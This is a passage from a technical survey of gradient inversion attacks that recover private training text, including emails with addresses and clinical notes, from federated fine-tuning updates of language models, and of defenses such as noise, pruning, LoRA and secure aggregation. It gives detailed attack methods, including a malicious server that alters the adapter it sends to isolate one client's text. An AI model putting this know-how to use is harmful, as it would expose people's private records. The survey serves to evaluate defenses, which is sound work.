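Shrikanth and colleagues tested two Pythia models and the larger GPT-J-6B on movie reviews, Enron emails, and medical articles. In the main test, the attacker tried to recover 128 movie-review sentences, 32 from each of four clients, from Pythia-160M's averaged update. Each sentence had at most 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, and every sentence the attack accepted was correct.

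In their headline result, they recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Results elsewhere in the paper are higher. With the same number and length of texts as in the main test, the attack recovered 123 of 128 pieces of email and 117 of 128 pieces of medical text. The recovered emails included a street address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's appointment.

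DAGER, FILM and the more recent SOMP recovered no exact sentences in any of these tests, even with few tokens. This measure is harsh on DAGER, which always misses the last token of a text under next-token training and so can't recover a whole sentence. But the new attack also scored higher in almost every setting on ROUGE-2, which gives credit for partial recovery.

The attack's success depended on how much text was averaged, and hardly at all on how many clients supplied it. With 512 sentences of at most eight tokens, the attack recovered 43.2% when 64 clients held eight sentences each, and 40.8% when four clients held 128 each.

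The attack has several limits, starting with the type of model. GPT-2 and the Llama models run attention and the feed-forward network one after the other, so the equation for *G*<sub>ff</sub> doesn't apply to them. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them exactly right, out of more than 2,200 that the clients had used across all the tests. On Mistral-7B, a larger model of the same type, it recovered seven of 32.

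The attack also works less well on long texts. With 32 emails, it recovered everything when they were cut to between 16 and 48 tokens, but much less at 96 tokens. Precision, the share of accepted sentences that are correct, fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96. The paper's claim of 100% precision therefore holds only for short texts, and a clinical note can run to 800 tokens.

Recovery also falls towards zero as the average includes more tokens. One reason is that if the first pass verifies nothing, the loop has nothing to subtract and cannot start. The largest average that Shrikanth and colleagues tried contained 65,536 tokens.

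Adding random noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery of the text to zero at every noise level tested. So did FedAdam, a variant of federated averaging in which the server rescales each entry of the update. In the first round, the rescaled update shows little more than whether each entry was positive or negative. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attacker who took the rescaling into account might still succeed. Clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, had no effect.

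### Recovering long texts from a server's view

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attack from the server's side and target longer texts. Like the curious client, their server treats a mixed gradient as a sum of single texts' gradients, but it uses the span test to build the list of candidates. Attention layers consist of several heads, each working on its own slice of the numbers. SOMP measures how far each vocabulary token lies from the span of each head's gradient and keeps the best few thousand tokens. A search assembles these tokens into candidate texts. SOMP then picks the candidate whose gradient best matches the mixture, adjusts the weights of all the texts chosen so far, subtracts their weighted gradients from the mixture, and looks for the next text. Removing this selection stage reduced performance more than removing any other part of the method.

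With 16 movie reviews of up to 512 tokens each, the SOMP attack scored 76.4% on ROUGE-L against GPT-J-6B, and DAGER scored 31.6%. Together, the reviews could contain up to 8,192 tokens, twice the model's hidden dimension. Even with four reviews, whose total stays below the hidden dimension, SOMP scored 89.3% and DAGER 58.4%, because DAGER's search works poorly on several long texts at once. These scores may not be ROUGE-L, because the paper's appendix labels the same figures for batches of four and eight reviews as ROUGE-2. SOMP also recovered text in German, Chinese, Italian and French, and still recovered some with 128 reviews in the batch.

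SOMP doesn't verify individual texts, so its output mixes exact passages with errors. In one example from a review, it turned "I cannot stay indifferent" into "I cannot stay different". Whoever runs the server would learn a lot about the review but couldn't be sure of any particular word. In a clinical note, a similar mistake could reverse a diagnosis.

### Is the threat realistic?

Other researchers think the danger of gradient inversion is overstated. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, found that some attacks on images relied on strong assumptions and could be much weaker without them. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments published at USENIX Security 2025, call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The two sides disagree mainly about local training,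 dropout, how far results on images apply to text, and how much text a typical update covers.

Du and colleagues found that a few local steps were enough to protect images. With batches of four small pictures, the best attacks produced recognisable copies after one step but not after four. Wang and Li report a similar result for text in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. Using the LAMP attack, they recovered "julie felt hot" perfectly from BERT's gradient, but none of it from the updated weights.

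However, they got this result even after a single local step. After one step of plain gradient descent, the server can recover the exact gradient from the update. The attack must therefore have failed because of how it searched or because the client used a more complicated training rule, so its failure doesn't show that the update is safe. Attacks that rely on the span test work much better after local training. SOMP reached a ROUGE-1 score of 95.7% after a client had trained GPT-2 for 20 passes over short movie reviews, and Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates.

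Dropout is the second point of dispute. Like Feng and colleagues, Wang and Li noticed that earlier attacks ran with dropout off, which made recovery look easier. Turning it on at the usual rate of 0.1 cut LAMP's ROUGE-1 score on a movie-review sentence from 73.7% to 33.3%. Wang and Li conclude that models with dropout have built-in protection. GRAB has since recovered text with dropout on, and some recent models, including Llama, turn it off by default. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) are also sceptical of the attacks, but they don't rely on dropout as a defence in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They switch it off in their experiments because an attacker can infer from updates on small batches which connections were missing.

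Valadi and colleagues, who revised their study in October 2026, give the strongest evidence that attacks on images are unlikely to work. They strengthened an existing attack and still found that reconstruction was improbable with modern, well-tuned image models, even when the client trained on a single picture. They leave open whether this holds for other kinds of data. There is good reason to think it doesn't hold for text, because an attacker can test every possible token from a known list, whereas recovering a picture means searching a continuous range of colours. Du, Valadi, and Wang and Li all studied gradient matching, which doesn't use this advantage. Wang and Li took LAMP to be the strongest attack on text, which was reasonable before DAGER.

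Du and colleagues also found that attacks on images work only in the early rounds of training, when the model is still learning the basics. This gives little protection in fine-tuning, because attacks on text succeed against pretrained models. They prove that different data can produce the same gradient if the private data contain more numbers than the model has parameters. For GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, this limit would apply only at about 5,400 sentences of 30 tokens, but practical attacks fail well before that.

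The two sides disagree less about the amount of text. Wang and Li recommend long texts, large batches and many passes over the data. Long texts and large batches also defeat the newest attacks if they add up to enough text. A hospital that trains on 600 notes of 800 tokens puts 480,000 tokens into its update, seven times as many as the largest average that Shrikanth and colleagues tried. The 6,500 phones in a round of Google's keyboard training would need to contribute only about ten tokens each to match that largest average. No published attack comes close to recovering whole texts from mixtures of this size.

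Averaging offers less protection in small federations. Wilson and colleagues point out that hospitals often train together because each has few records. If three clinics each sent a gradient computed from eight short messages, the attacks on text could easily recover text from them, even with secure aggregation. Neither side has established how common such federations are, because both have tested simulated clients rather than surveying real ones.

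Wang and Li conclude from a failed attack that there is no immediate need for special defences, but Shrikanth and colleagues think federated fine-tuning needs explicit privacy protection, since each new attack has worked on mixtures that defeated the one before.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that a participant could extract, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, not text, and nobody had shown that an attack on it would work.

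## Does sending only the largest gradient entries hide the text?

Averaging hides text when an update covers a lot of it, but a few clinics with a few notes each cannot rely on that. They could instead send only part of each gradient. Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov proposed this in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* in 2015, before anyone had recovered text from gradients. In their method, selective sharing, each participant trains on its own data and uploads a small fraction of its gradient, such as the largest entries. On images of handwritten digits, participants who shared 1% of their gradients reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for pooled training and 93.2% for training alone.

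Two years later Briland Hitaj, Giuseppe Ateniese and Fernando Pérez-Cruz attacked the scheme in *Deep Models Under the GAN*. Their attacker is another participant who wants to learn what a class in the victim's data looks like. The attacker trains a generator, a network that makes images, until the shared model assigns those images to the victim's class. The attacker then trains on the images under a false label and uploads the resulting update. The victim's next round of training corrects the error, which teaches the shared model finer details of the class, and the generator learns from those. Withholding most of the gradient doesn't help, because the attack doesn't depend on individual entries. It only needs the shared model to keep improving, which is the purpose of training together. The attack produces typical members of a class rather than particular records, so the leak is much more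 serious when the class is one person's face than when it is the digit 3.

Clients now usually send less in one of two ways. In top-*k* sparsification, the client sends the *k* entries of largest absolute value, along with their positions, and the server treats all the others as zero:

$$g'_i = \begin{cases} g_i & \text{if } |g_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

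With *k* = 2, only the two entries with the largest absolute values are kept, so the gradient (0.9, −0.1, 0.2, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). Attack papers usually call this pruning and report the share of entries removed, so 99% pruning keeps one entry in a hundred.

The other way is to send every entry with fewer bits. The most extreme version sends only the signs, one bit per entry. Milder versions round each entry to one of a few levels. If the levels are 0.25 apart, a quantiser called QSGD rounds 0.37 up to 0.5 with probability 0.48 and down to 0.25 with probability 0.52, so the rounded value equals the original on average. Many systems store gradients in 16 bits instead of 32.

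### How much room is left

BERT's base version has 110 million parameters and a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. One token takes log<sub>2</sub> 30,522 ≈ 14.9 bits to write down, so a text of 32 tokens takes at most about 480 bits. If a client keeps 1% of the gradient, it sends 1.1 million numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 35 million bits, more than 70,000 times what the text needs. The positions have room for the text even if somebody erases all the values:

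$$\log_2 \binom{110{,}000{,}000}{1{,}100{,}000} \approx 8.9 \text{ million bits}$$

Each entry needs 32 bits for its value and 27 for its position. Judging by size alone, the client would have to cut its update to about eight entries to make it too small to hold the text.

The count shows only that enough information may remain to recover the text, not that it does, since 35 million random bits take up the same space and contain none of the text. It also doesn't show whether an attacker could extract the text in a reasonable time. Only experiments can determine that, and they had opposite results depending on whether the attacker took the pruning into account.

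### Attacks that expect the pruning

Gradient matching looks for a text whose gradient is close to the one the client sent. Suppose the private text produces (0.9, −0.1, 0.2, −0.7) and the client sends (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). If an attacker guesses the right text and computes its full gradient, the squared distance from the sent gradient is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A wrong text that produces (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6) has a squared distance of only 0.02, so the attacker would choose it instead.

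The attacker can correct for this by seeing which entries are zero and setting the same entries of its own gradient to zero before comparing. The right text is then at distance zero, while the wrong one is still at 0.02. Feng and colleagues call this a pruning mask. They tested their attack, GRAB, with and without the mask, and with and without the step that learns the client's dropout pattern, which gives four variants. They used BERT-base with dropout on and the embeddings frozen. The table gives ROUGE-1 in per cent for each variant and, for each level of pruning, the Matthews correlation (MCC) of a model trained for two passes over CoLA. Without pruning, the MCC was 0.77.

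| Entries removed | MCC | LAMP (better version) | GRAB, neither | GRAB, dropout learning only | GRAB, pruning mask only | GRAB, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.72 | 27.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 79.7 | 89.2 |
| 90% | 0.67 | 7.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 72.7 | 89.4 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 76.0 | 87.6 |
| 99% | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 67.1 | 85.9 |

Every variant of GRAB without the mask recovered almost nothing. LAMP scored 27.9% at 75% pruning, 7.9% at 90%, and close to zero beyond that. TAG scored close to zero throughout. The mask alone raised recovery at 99% pruning to 67.1%. The full attack reached 85.9%, slightly below the 87.7% it scored on single sentences without pruning. It also found 60.2% of neighbouring word pairs, so it recovered much of the word order.

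Pruning 99% of the gradient entries cut the model's task score by two fifths but the attack's score by only two points. Clients can reduce the drop in the model's score with error feedback, which saves the discarded entries and adds them to later updates, but this would not remove information about the text from the entries they do send. These results are limited to sentences of a few words whose labels and lengths the attacker knew.

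The pruning mask is designed for one defence, but the attack in *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapts automatically to any defence. The attacker starts with public text that resembles the private text, computes the gradient of each public sentence with the shared model, and applies the client's defence. The attacker then trains a small neural network to predict each sentence from its defended gradient. The network learns the pattern the defence leaves in the gradients, so the attacker doesn't have to work it out. Training took about three hours on one graphics card.

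They attacked two models, one sentence at a time: a BERT classifier trained on CoLA, and a small next-token model trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they ran the older attack TAG, slightly adapted to each defence. The scores are again ROUGE-1.

| What the client sends | CoLA, TAG | CoLA, trained network | WikiText, TAG | WikiText, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
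| Full gradient | 51.2 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 86.9 |
| Largest 1% of entries | 43.3 | 60.1 | 48.5 | 64.2 |
| Signs only | 8.8 | 69.9 | 100.0 | 64.4 |

On CoLA, the trained network did slightly better with signs alone than with the full gradient. On WikiText, sending only the signs helped TAG recover every sentence perfectly. Wu and colleagues checked this suspicious result and concluded that comparing signs happened to give TAG a better distance measure than the one designed for full gradients. On the classifier, the same change nearly ruined TAG. Sending fewer bits can therefore make an attack much less or much more effective, and it's hard to know which in advance.

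The WikiText model has only 1.1 million trainable parameters, so the largest 1% of its gradient entries amounts to about 11,000 numbers. Those were enough to recover most of a 16-token text. The attacker may not need training text similar to the private text. When Wu and colleagues trained the attack on random strings of words, using only word frequencies, its score on the pruned WikiText gradients rose to 82.6%, though on CoLA it fell to 35.7%. The attack's main weakness is scale, because it has to learn a separate answer for every position in every text, and Wu and colleagues expect larger batches to make this harder.

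TAG's scores also show how much a test depends on the attacker's preparation. With 99% of entries removed, the adjusted TAG scored 43.3% on CoLA, while Feng and colleagues measured 0.0% for an unadjusted version. Part of the gap may come from their keeping dropout on. Tested against the unadjusted version alone, pruning would have looked like a nearly perfect defence. A fair test has to assume an adaptive attack, designed by somebody who knows exactly what the client does to its gradient. This is a modest assumption for pruning because, as *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes, a server can count the non-zero entries to learn how much a client has pruned.

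Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, reached the same view after reconstructing images from quantised and top-*k* gradients. Their attack searches over a compact version of the image, which leaves fewer unknowns to solve for. They argue that privacy should not be treated as a by-product of compression.

### Rounding, noise and the span test

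The span test is more fragile than gradient matching because it depends on exact linear relations between the entries. In the earlier example with a vocabulary of four words, the gradient's two columns were (2, 1, 3) and (−1, 3, 2), and the private words were the ones whose vectors lay in the plane the columns span. If the client keeps only the four largest entries, the columns become (2, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 2). These span a different plane that contains none of the four words' vectors, so the test rejects the private words along with the others.

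An attacker might be able to recover the missing entries. A matrix that combines only 20 token vectors has far fewer independent numbers than entries, so the rest of the matrix is sometimes enough to work them out. At 99% pruning, too few entries would remain, because a 768 by 768 matrix of rank 20 has about 30,000 independent numbers and pruning would leave about 5,900 entries on average. At 90%, about 59,000 would remain, which might be enough, although the usual methods assume that entries go missing at random and top-*k* removes the small ones. *TIGER*, the 2026 attack that replaced the yes-or-no test with a continuous one, lists compression among the defences still to test.

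The experiment does show that low precision fails to hide the text. It used the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps about three significant digits, so rounding can change an entry by up to 0.4%. Errors of this size push the true words past DAGER's threshold of 10<sup>−5</sup>, and DAGER's score on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, fell to zero. On the same gradients, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. On the encoder EmbeddingGemma, TIGER's ROUGE-1 fell from 72.2% to 65.5%.

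TIGER tolerates rounding because it relies on the total distance from the spans of 15 layers rather than accepting or rejecting a word on a single measurement. It also starts from vectors, up to 500 for each position, that resemble those of public text. Rounding changes each span slightly, but the true word still has a smaller total distance than the alternatives. TIGER picks the nearest real token only at the end. In a decoder, it can then treat the recovered words as fixed and move on to the next position, as DAGER does. Film reviews worked as well as Wikipedia for choosing the starting vectors, so the public text need not resemble the private text much.

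Random noise in the gradient has a similar effect to rounding, and the same comparison gave the same result. DAGER scored zero with any noise. The table gives TIGER's ROUGE-1 on Gemma-3-4B for 16-token texts, by the standard deviation of the noise added to every entry.

| Texts in the batch | No noise | 10<sup>−5</sup> | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−3</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
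| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

A single text can still be recovered under a lot of noise, but with even two texts, half the words are lost at a noise level of 10<sup>−4</sup>. EmbeddingGemma's gradients are even more sensitive to noise. At 10<sup>−5</sup>, the score for a single text fell from 90.8% to 48.1%.

These tests may understate how well noise defends against the attack. Before running the attack, the team fine-tuned Gemma on questions about invented facts and found that its accuracy hardly changed until the noise passed 10<sup>−2</sup>. They then tested the attack only with noise up to 10<sup>−3</sup>. Noise between these two levels would have barely reduced accuracy on this task and would probably have weakened the attack further. A formal privacy guarantee would also require capping how much each text can contribute to the gradient and scaling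 the noise to that cap.

### Evidence in favour of compression

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning*, come closest to a case for compression as a defence. They compared top-*k* with PowerSGD, which replaces a gradient matrix *M* by the product of two thin ones:

$$M \approx PQ^\top, \qquad M \in \mathbb{R}^{n\times m},\; P \in \mathbb{R}^{n\times r},\; Q \in \mathbb{R}^{m\times r}$$

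At rank *r* = 1, a 768 by 768 matrix shrinks from 589,824 numbers to 1,536. The attacks targeted ResNet-18, an image model, and the recovered pictures were scored by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for a perfect copy and close to 0 for an unrelated picture. The top-*k* setting in each row sends about as much data as the PowerSGD setting.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
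| No compression | 0.345 | 0.558 | 0.869 |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.071 |
| Top-*k*, same size | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| PowerSGD, rank 50 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.613 |
| Top-*k*, same size | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.172 |

Strong compression ruined the reconstructions on all three datasets. With mild compression, top-*k* usually protected the data better than PowerSGD, but did slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

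They also argue theoretically that compression changes the gradient's direction, so even the true picture's gradient cannot match it perfectly, and the attack can never drive its error to zero. This is correct for an attacker who compares a full gradient with a compressed one, as theirs did and as in the four-number example above. The mismatch disappears once the attacker compresses its own gradient in the same way. The reconstructions therefore show how an old attack performs against compression, on ten pictures per setting. They don't support the broader conclusion that compression protects privacy, least of all for text.

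In the same experiments, compression made little difference to the success of membership inference, except for a clear drop on CIFAR-100 at the strongest top-*k* settings. The researchers suggest that membership inference may be a poor measure of privacy here. A simpler explanation is that their membership attacks use the trained model's predictions, not the gradients. If compressed training produces a model that has learned the same examples, its predictions will reveal the same members.

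### The positions leak too

A top-*k* update reveals which gradient entries were largest as well as their values, and that choice of entries depends on the data. Shokri and Shmatikov identified it as a source of leakage separate from the values. For text, the clearest case is the embedding gradient of a model with a separate output table. If the client's list of positions includes one in row 1,734, the text contained token 1,734, whatever the value was. Freezing the embedding table removes this leak, but the largest entries in other layers also tend to depend on what the text was about.

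In *OLIVE*, Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022) showed how much an attacker can learn from positions alone. They studied servers that add up the updates inside protected hardware, which hides the values but can reveal which memory addresses the program touches, and so the positions. Each simulated client held data from a few classes, which the attacker tried to identify. For every class, the attacker used public examples to compute which entries would be largest. It then measured how much their positions overlapped with the client's by dividing the number of positions in both lists by the number in either.

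On CIFAR-100, where each client held two of the 100 classes, the attack identified each client's classes about 90% of the time when clients sent the largest 1.25% of gradient entries. It succeeded nearly every time when they sent only 0.3%, about 600 positions, and did poorly when they sent 10%. Sending less made this attack stronger because the very largest entries are the most specific to a class, and a longer list dilutes them with entries that every client shares. The attacker needed little public data; ten examples per class were enough for handwritten digits.

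The evidence covers images and shopping records but not text. The same approach could plausibly reveal which kinds of diagnosis a clinic's notes concern, which may be sensitive even if the attacker doesn't recover any sentences. An ordinary federated server wouldn't need to spy on memory, since clients send it the positions of the entries.

A client can avoid this leak by choosing positions at random, because random positions don't depend on the data. The values it sends still reveal information, however, and the model learns less from each update than with top-*k*, especially when clients send less than 1% of the entries.

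Secure aggregation is the obvious way to hide both values and positions, but it works poorly with top-*k* because its masks cancel only if two clients add matching masks to the same entry. If hospital A sends entries 1 and 4 and hospital B sends entries 2 and 4, nothing cancels A's mask on entry 1. The hospitals could send masked zeros everywhere else, but that would use up all the bandwidth they had saved. They could also agree on a common list of positions, but different clients' largest entries overlap very little in practice, so the list would leave out many of them. *Private Read-Update-Write with Controllable Information Leakage for Storage-Efficient Federated Learning* (2023) presents schemes that are guaranteed to hide values and positions, apart from a leak whose size the designer sets, however much computing power the attacker has. The schemes trade off this leak against communication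 and storage.

*Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) solves the problem differently with Clover, a system that spreads trust over three servers run by separate organisations. A client whose sparsified update is (0, 5, 0, 0, 7), for example, moves the non-zero values to the front, giving (5, 7, 0, 0, 0), and records the permutation that returns the first value to place two and the second to place five. The client must then send the values and the permutation to the servers without revealing either to any server.

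The client splits each value into three random-looking shares that add up to it. If arithmetic wraps around at 100, the value 5 might become 62, 17 and 26, whose sum is 105. Each server receives two of the three shares and can't learn anything about the value without the third. The client also splits the permutation into three shuffles, which produce the right arrangement when the servers apply them one after another. Two of the shuffles are random, and the client computes the third so that the result is correct. Each server knows two of the three shuffles.

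The servers pad the list with shares of zero and then carry out the shuffles in turn. For each shuffle, the two servers that know it rearrange their shares, mix in fresh random numbers that add up to zero, and pass new shares to the third server, which cannot tell what moved where. At the end the three servers hold shares of (0, 5, 0, 0, 7), though none of them has seen a value or a position. They add up the shares from all clients, add noise to the total, and reveal only the result.

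Sending whole shuffles would add more data to the upload than top-*k* removes. Two of the three shuffles are random, so the client sends them as short seeds from which the servers generate the full lists. For the third, it sends only the destinations of the *k* values it kept, because the zeros are interchangeable. This brings the upload to 8*k* numbers plus four seeds. A client that keeps 1% of BERT's gradient sends 8.8 million numbers instead of 110 million.

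Clover protects clients as long as no two servers work together, since any two hold all the shares and could read every update. Xu and colleagues add checks that detect a single server tampering with the calculation, but these make the servers' work up to 3.67 times slower. In their tests with 100 clients and vectors of 100,000 entries, Clover needed up to 12,000 times less server computation than a general-purpose cryptographic method for writing to hidden positions. BERT's gradient is 1,100 times longer than those vectors, and the servers must shuffle the full length for every client in every round.

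## Does sharing only some layers or a small adapter hide the text?

The positions of top-*k* entries leak information because they depend on each client's data. Clients can avoid this by agreeing in advance which parameters to train, such as one layer or a small adapter, and freezing the rest. They then all send the same entries, so the masks of secure aggregation cancel as usual. The positions no longer reveal anything about a client's data, but the values are still computed from the private text.

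### One layer can be enough

In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) recovered text from the gradient of just one transformer layer, or of one component such as a single attention matrix. In BERT's base version, such a matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, or 0.54% of the model, but its gradient still gives about 25 equations for each unknown number in a 30-token sentence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of attack with larger batches in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* and recovered less text, but still some.

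Like Du and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues prove that different inputs can produce the same update once a batch contains more numbers than the update does, which seems to favour sending less. If the inputs are word vectors, a batch passes this size for a single 768 by 768 matrix at just over 768 tokens. Under some smoothness conditions, some of the inputs that produce the same update are arbitrarily close to the true ones. However, these inputs can be any lists of numbers, while real text can only use vectors from a fixed table. Other texts can't be arbitrarily close to the true one, so the theorem doesn't show that two real texts ever produce the same update. Zhang and colleagues say that it isn't an absolute privacy guarantee and doesn't rule out an accurate approximate reconstruction.

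Sharing only the last layers doesn't obviously help either. The earlier layers are frozen, so the server has exact copies of them and can compute the input to the first trained layer for any opening of a text. With a decoder, the server could in principle run the span test on that layer, one word at a time, but it would have to test far more openings because it can no longer get a list of words from the first layer. With an encoder, as before, the search soon becomes impractical.

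Clients that fine-tune often freeze the embedding table as well, which stops FILM but not the span test or GRAB. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) point out in *MineGrad* that freezing the table also blocks a 2025 attack that searches directly over tokens, because it needs the embedding gradient. Freezing helps the span test a little, because the client's word vectors stay identical to the server's throughout local training.

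### What a LoRA gradient contains

A layer with LoRA turns a token's vector *x* into (*W* + *BA*)*x*. The matrix *A* narrows *x* from *d* numbers to *r*, *B* widens the result again, and *W* is frozen. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the vector of token *i*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. If the client trained *W*, its gradient would be *G* = Σ *e<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>. The client trains *A* and *B* instead, and the chain rule gives

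$$\nabla_B = G A^\top = \sum_i e_i (A x_i)^\top, \qquad \nabla_A = B^\top G = \sum_i (B^\top e_i)\, x_i^\top$$

The server therefore receives two projections of the full gradient. LoRA normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Because *B* = 0, the gradient of *A* is exactly zero at the first step. The gradient of *B* is nonzero, but it contains each token vector only in a form that *A* has reduced to *r* numbers. Once *B* is nonzero, the gradient of *A* consists of *r* rows, each a weighted sum of complete token vectors.

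The two private words in the earlier example are *a* = (1, 0, 1) and *b* = (0, 1, 1). With an adapter of rank 1, if the weights *B*<sup>⊤</sup>*e* are 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, the gradient of *A* is the single row 2*a* + *b* = (2, 1, 3). This row spans only its own multiples, and neither word is one of them, so the span test rejects both. If the text had contained only *a*, the row would have been (2, 0, 2), and *a* would have passed.

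The gradient of *A* has only *r* rows, so it can span all the token vectors only if there are at most *r* of them. The gradient of *B* can instead fail to rule out wrong words. Once a text has *r* tokens or more, their narrowed vectors can fill all *r* dimensions, and then every word in the vocabulary passes the span test.

Sami and colleagues report that the rank is usually between 1 and 64. At rank 16, which the hospital study used, the limit on recoverable text is one short sentence, compared with about 4,096 tokens for the full gradient. Under this limit, a bigger model no longer helps the attacker. When Sami and colleagues ran the DAGER attack on texts of 16 tokens, its performance dropped sharply once the rank fell below 16.

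The rank limit applies only to a single matrix in a single update. The query and value matrices of an attention layer read the same token vectors, so an attacker can combine the gradient rows from both of their adapters. The attacker can also combine rows across rounds if a client trains on the same notes again and the embeddings are frozen, because the first layer then receives the same vectors and each round provides up to *r* new weighted sums of them. Fifty rounds at rank 16 could in principle supply enough rows for a note of 800 tokens. Dropout and rounding would make recovery harder, and the backpropagated errors that weight the sums may change too little between rounds for the new rows to be useful.

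Ordinary fine-tuning creates a bigger obstacle because clients mostly train adapters with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale every entry using running averages of past gradients. The update is then no longer the plain weighted sum of token vectors that the span test needs. This makes a narrow LoRA adapter hard for an honest-but-curious server to attack with the span test, but it doesn't guarantee protection against other kinds of attack.

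### Wider adapters leak to an honest-but-curious server

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* presents UTR, an attack by a server that follows the protocol. The abstract calls its targets low-rank adapters, but UTR attacks an older design, the bottleneck adapter, and the paper states that the attack wouldn't directly apply to other kinds. A bottleneck adapter narrows each vector, sets negative numbers to zero, and widens the result. In the experiments, clients insert one adapter after the embedding table and others between the transformer layers.

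The narrowing layer consists of neurons, each with a row of weights *w<sub>j</sub>* and a bias *b<sub>j</sub>*, a number added to its output. A neuron whose output would be negative stays off and contributes nothing to the gradient. If *S<sub>j</sub>* is the set of tokens that switch neuron *j* on, and *δ<sub>ij</sub>* is the slope of the loss with respect to its output at token *i*, then

$$\frac{\nabla w_j}{\nabla b_j} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_j} \delta_{ij}\, x_i}{\sum_{i \in S_j} \delta_{ij}}$$

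This ratio is a weighted average of the vectors that switched the neuron on. If only one token switched it on, the ratio is that token's vector. Usually several tokens did, so UTR collects the ratios from all neurons and runs the span test on the whole vocabulary to get a list of words. It then builds sentences from the list and discards any with repeated neighbouring words, grammatical errors or little coherence. Of the rest, it keeps those whose internal vectors lie in the span of the next adapter's gradient.

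UTR reached a ROUGE-1 of 100% for 128 CoLA sentences on the two larger models, and for 128 Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews on Qwen2.5-7B. With GPT-2 Large it recovered batches of 32 reviews almost perfectly but nothing from batches of 64. The paper's theorem offers a better explanation for this failure than GPT-2's one-way attention, which the paper blames, because Qwen2.5 also reads in one direction. Under the theorem, the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than the narrowing layer has neurons. GPT-2 Large's adapter had 640 neurons, half the model's hidden dimension of 1,280. Sixty-four of the reviews contain about 1,300 tokens, counting repeats, while 128 CoLA sentences contain just under 1,000, many of them the same common words.

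These adapters were therefore at least ten times as wide as a LoRA adapter at the top of the usual range. Narrower adapters leaked less, which agrees with the theorem and suggests that width matters more than whether the rest of the model is frozen. Pruning also weakened the attack, which recovered about 60 to 65% of the text with 90% of entries removed and about 25% with 99% removed. UTR does not account for missing entries, so an attack designed for pruning might recover more.

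### A server that chooses the model

An honest-but-curious server receives weighted sums of token vectors and must separate them. A malicious server can choose the weights in those sums by changing the model it sends out. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) described the principle. The server adds a layer whose neurons respond to different ranges of a simple quantity calculated from the input. If only one of a client's inputs falls into a range, the server can isolate that input's contribution to the gradient. The server needs only a rough estimate of how the quantity varies across users' data, which it can get from a small amount of similar data.

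MineGrad applies the idea to LoRA. The server supplies the frozen model and the adapter matrices, and alters both. The altered frozen layers pass the token vectors forward almost unchanged. The altered adapter gives one position in the text far more weight than all the others in each of its *r* sums. Each sum is then almost entirely one token's vector, which the server identifies using the embedding table. Adapters in other layers target other positions, so the rank limits the number of tokens revealed per layer, not the total.

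With rank-4 adapters, four layers are enough to recover a text of 16 tokens. Sami and colleagues recovered such texts from five datasets with a ROUGE-L of 100% on three of their four main models, and of 91 to 94% on BERT-large. On GPT-2 they recovered over 99% of tokens. At 32 tokens, recovery on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fell to about 80%, though replacing the word vectors with more distinct ones improved it. Because the attack uses the last layer for another purpose, it could recover at most 44 tokens from a twelve-layer model with one rank-4 adapter per layer, and a clinical note is much longer than that.

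Larger batches also weaken the attack, because each sum then averages the words at one position across all the texts. Sami and colleagues recovered over 97% of the tokens from batches of eight texts and between 42 and 52% from batches of 64. For a batch, the attack finds which words appeared at a given position but not which text each came from.

Secure aggregation doesn't stop the attack. The server sends the altered adapter to one client and zeros to everyone else. The others then return zero gradients for those matrices, so the sum the server decrypts is the victim's own gradient. With 25 to 100 clients, recovery of 16-token texts stayed at 100%. The protocol hides individual updates as designed, but it doesn't check that all clients received the same model.

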